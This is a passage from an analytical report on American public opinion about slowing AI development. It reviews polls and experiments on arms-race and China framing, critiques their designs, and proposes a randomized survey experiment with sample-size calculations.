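In 2018, more than a third of the control group had no position on military investment, answering "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know". People without firm opinions are usually easier to persuade. AI has since become widely discussed, and Trump has taken a side on slowing it down. Musk now runs an AI company. Military AI is also no longer hypothetical, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that the United States used AI to select targets in its 2026 strikes on Iran.

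These changes could make the articles less effective, because more people have made up their minds, or more effective, because the dangers seem more real. We can't tell from the 2018 results which is right. Those results are also about military spending and cooperation with China, while the current debate is mainly about how fast private companies should develop AI.

### When another country builds the weapon first

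A much larger shift appeared in Gallup's 2025 survey with SCSP. Vigers and Lall report that support for the United States developing autonomous AI weapons rose from 39 to 53 percent, and opposition fell from 48 to 32 percent, when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations were developing them first.

The 14-point rise in support closely matches an older result. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports a 2018 survey by Darrell West of Brookings in which support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 to 45 percent if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) similarly describes an experiment in which support for autonomous weapons rose when the researcher presented them as more necessary.

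Americans' views of a weapon thus seem to depend partly on what rivals do. This is weaker evidence about the effect of perceived lead, because the question described a hypothetical act by another country and gave no information about which country has the better AI. A person may think the United States is far ahead in AI and still want it to have any weapon that an enemy has.

Weapons are also a special case, because many people believe that having the same weapon as an enemy deters an attack. No similar reasoning applies to releasing a chatbot without testing it. If Gallup put both questions to the same people, as the report's wording suggests, some may have changed their answer because they thought the second question called for a different one. Gallup could check by asking a random half of the sample only the second question.

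In an experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues told respondents, at random, that the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, this made no significant difference to support, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect it. As in the arms race experiment, a text about danger changed people's answers more than a text about the opponent did. However, the experiment compared two kinds of enemy, so it doesn't show what would happen if people learned that the enemy already had the weapon. *AI on the Battlefield?* comes closer, with an experiment among 2,500 Americans on whether external threats increase support for developing these weapons, but its abstract does not give the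 result.

### Asking again after mentioning China

The evidence that seems strongest for the political claim comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project associated with former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit or allow rapid AI development, then asked again after they had considered the possibility of China becoming the world leader in AI.

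| Preferred policy | First answer | After considering Chinese leadership | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid development | 66% | 50% | −16 |
| Allow development as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 |
| Neither answer | 15% | 17% | +2 |

This project measured almost exactly willingness to slow development, which neither the arms race experiment nor the weapons questions did. But it describes no control group. The same people answered twice, and the second time they knew what had changed in between. Some will have changed their answers because they found the argument convincing, and others because they guessed that the pollster expected them to. Some people also change their answers for no reason when a survey repeats a question.

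The material between the two questions was probably also one-sided. The project asked whether the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to Americans' safety than rapid development at home (43 percent agreed), and whether people trusted the party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI (74 percent did not). If these questions came before the repeated question, respondents had been thinking about a hostile and untrustworthy China and had heard nothing about the dangers of racing. The project's summary gives no sample size or interview dates. Its section "How to use this data" points out that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions.

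These flaws probably make 16 points an overestimate of the effect of mentioning China once, so the support that remained is more informative. After an argument designed to favor speed, limits still led by 17 points, and support for them was at least about 76 percent of its earlier level (50 ÷ 66). Before the argument, 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats favored limits. The large party differences that other pollsters found in September 2026 were not yet visible.

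Even with a control group, this design would have tested the effect of perceived threat more than the effect of beliefs about who leads, because respondents considered a possible future and learned nothing about who is ahead today.

The Change Research question about stricter rules, reported by Swartz, mentions that China might take the lead. Every respondent got that wording, so the result can't show how much the mention of China lowered support. A split-ballot experiment could easily measure that effect by leaving those words out for half the sample.

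### Safety, innovation and trust in China

Two international studies from 2026 used better samples or designs, though neither tested the claim directly. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans from an online panel. They ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which respondents choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature affects a proposal's appeal.

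Each proposal for regulating AI aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56 percent of the time against 44. This understates the preference, because in 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim and the aim couldn't affect the choice. If *p* is the share choosing safety when the two aims differed, then

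0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56,

so *p* is about 0.61. The preference in the United States was among the strongest, along with those in Britain and Germany. It held equally for AI in warfare, where a short introduction had just told respondents that AI could bring an advantage on the battlefield, although that result combines all seven countries.

Three in five is a much smaller majority than the 80 percent who chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's survey, partly because the other two features also influenced people's choices. The main analysis also included people who failed a demanding attention check, and careless answers pull the result toward an even split. The experiment is still useful because it did not rely on a single sentence that might favor one side.

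Because Lundgren and Tallberg assigned the proposals' aims at random, they can say that a safety aim causes people to prefer a proposal, but not which beliefs make them prefer safety. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, but those views were not randomly assigned, and the proposals didn't mention China or who leads. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while respondents in five other countries preferred international ones. The researchers suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are more reluctant to accept international rules because of their countries' competitive position. Beliefs about who leads might matter here, but national pride or distrust of international bodies would produce the same result.

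Jungherr and colleagues asked more directly about China, in a survey that did not include an experiment. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, about six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human control. Respondents also rated how much they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly.

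Trust in China did not predict support for military AI in any country. If fear of China made Americans want to press ahead, those who trusted China least should have been the most supportive. Americans' trust in their own country weakly predicted support. Each extra point of trust went with 0.06 more points of support on a seven-point scale, so the most and least trusting Americans would differ by about 0.36 points (6 × 0.06). Across all nine countries, people who saw the most benefit in AI would differ from those who saw the least by 2.7 points (6 × 0.45).

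The analysis may have failed to detect a real link with trust in China. If nearly all Americans distrust China, too few trust it to allow a good comparison. The model also adjusted for people's general willingness to use military force, which was the second strongest predictor. Fear of China may be one reason people are willing to use force, in which case the adjustment removed part of the effect of that fear.

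People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think their country needs AI because it is so dangerous, though they acknowledge that they can't confirm this with their data. People who are more afraid of AI generally favor rules for its civilian use. The same person could therefore want strict limits on companies and rapid development by the military, and a general question about "AI development" would capture neither view.

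### The experiment that is still missing

Zhang and Dafoe called for research on how accurate information about American and Chinese capabilities affects public opinion. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether such information changes Americans' willingness to accept slower AI development. The closest recent work is Zhang and Zu's conference poster, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*. In a pilot with 199 Americans, they varied who owned a technology and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Support averaged 3.5 for American technology and 2.6 for advanced technology owned by a competing country. This is weak evidence about support for slower American development, because the sample was small and respondents were judging the use of technology from an unnamed foreign country. The result does suggest that rivalry can lead people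 to want more regulation of a rival's technology.

A direct test needs three random groups, one that reads that the United States is ahead, one that reads that China is ahead, and one that reads nothing. The texts should be true, both for ethical reasons and because respondents may have seen the facts elsewhere. This is possible because each country leads on some measures:

> *United States ahead:* Independent tests show that American companies make the world's most capable AI systems. Since 2023, the best Chinese systems have been about seven months behind on average. The United States also has about 12 times as many data centers as China.
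>
> *China ahead:* China publishes more AI research than the United States and receives more AI patents. It installs about nine times as many industrial robots. Developers around the world also download Chinese AI models more often than American ones.

Neither text mentions danger, the military or regulation. The main comparison should be between the two groups that read a text, because both have just been reminded of China and differ only in what they read about it. Comparing them with the third group, which reads no text, shows whether the reminder itself has an effect. Both texts are selective, so everyone should see the full US–China comparison at the end of the survey.

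The survey should ask about party, the importance of leading and general fear of AI before respondents read the texts, since the texts could change their answers. The political claim applies best to people who care about leading, so the researchers should check whether the effect is larger among them. After the texts, the survey should measure support for slower development, for example with Gallup's choice between safety rules and speed, and then ask about a temporary pause. It should ask which country respondents think is ahead only after these questions.

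That last question checks whether the texts changed anyone's belief. If they didn't, equal support in all groups would mean nothing. It also allows an estimate of how much the belief itself matters. Suppose that 60 percent of those who read the China text say China is ahead, compared with 30 percent of those who read the American one, and that support for safety rules is 75 percent in the first group and 80 percent in the second. The texts changed the belief of about 30 percent of people, so among them the average effect on support was

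5 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 17 points.

This holds only if the texts influenced support through that belief alone. Reading that China is ahead may also make China seem more dangerous, and reading about robots may make people worry about jobs. Lundgren and Tallberg reduced a similar problem by giving their options parallel wording and equal length. The researchers should also ask about perceived threat and job losses after measuring support. If those answers differ between the groups, the experiment still shows the effect of the texts, but it can't isolate the effect of beliefs about who leads.

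#### How many people it needs

The sample must be large enough to detect an effect of realistic size. If support is *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in the other, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 95 percent standard for ruling out chance. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent *power*, which means that if the effect is real, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For a fall from 80 to 75 percent,

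n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,090.

| Fall in support | People per group | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 870 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 3,270 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,940 | 8,820 |
| 48% to 43% | 1,550 | 4,650 |

The last row uses the share who wanted a pause in September 2026. It requires more people because answers vary most when opinion is evenly divided. By the same formula, the arms race experiment, with about 500 people in each group, had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 9 points or more.

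Weighting raises the sample sizes needed. With weights like those in the AP-NORC poll, each group would need about 2,050 people to detect the 5-point fall. Weak texts are a bigger problem. If they change the beliefs of only 20 percent of people, a belief that lowers support by 15 points would produce a difference of just 3 points, so the third row of the table applies. A small pilot should test whether the texts change beliefs before anyone pays for the full survey.

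The researchers should register the main comparison in advance and interview some respondents again a week or two later, because the effect of a single text often fades. At little extra cost, they could also test whether support depends on what China does. They would ask a random half of each group whether they support a slowdown "even if China does not slow down", and the other half whether they support one "if China agrees to do the same". With 3,270 people, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 3 points. This comparison would address the objection that China would carry on, which a respondent can accept whichever country they think is ahead.
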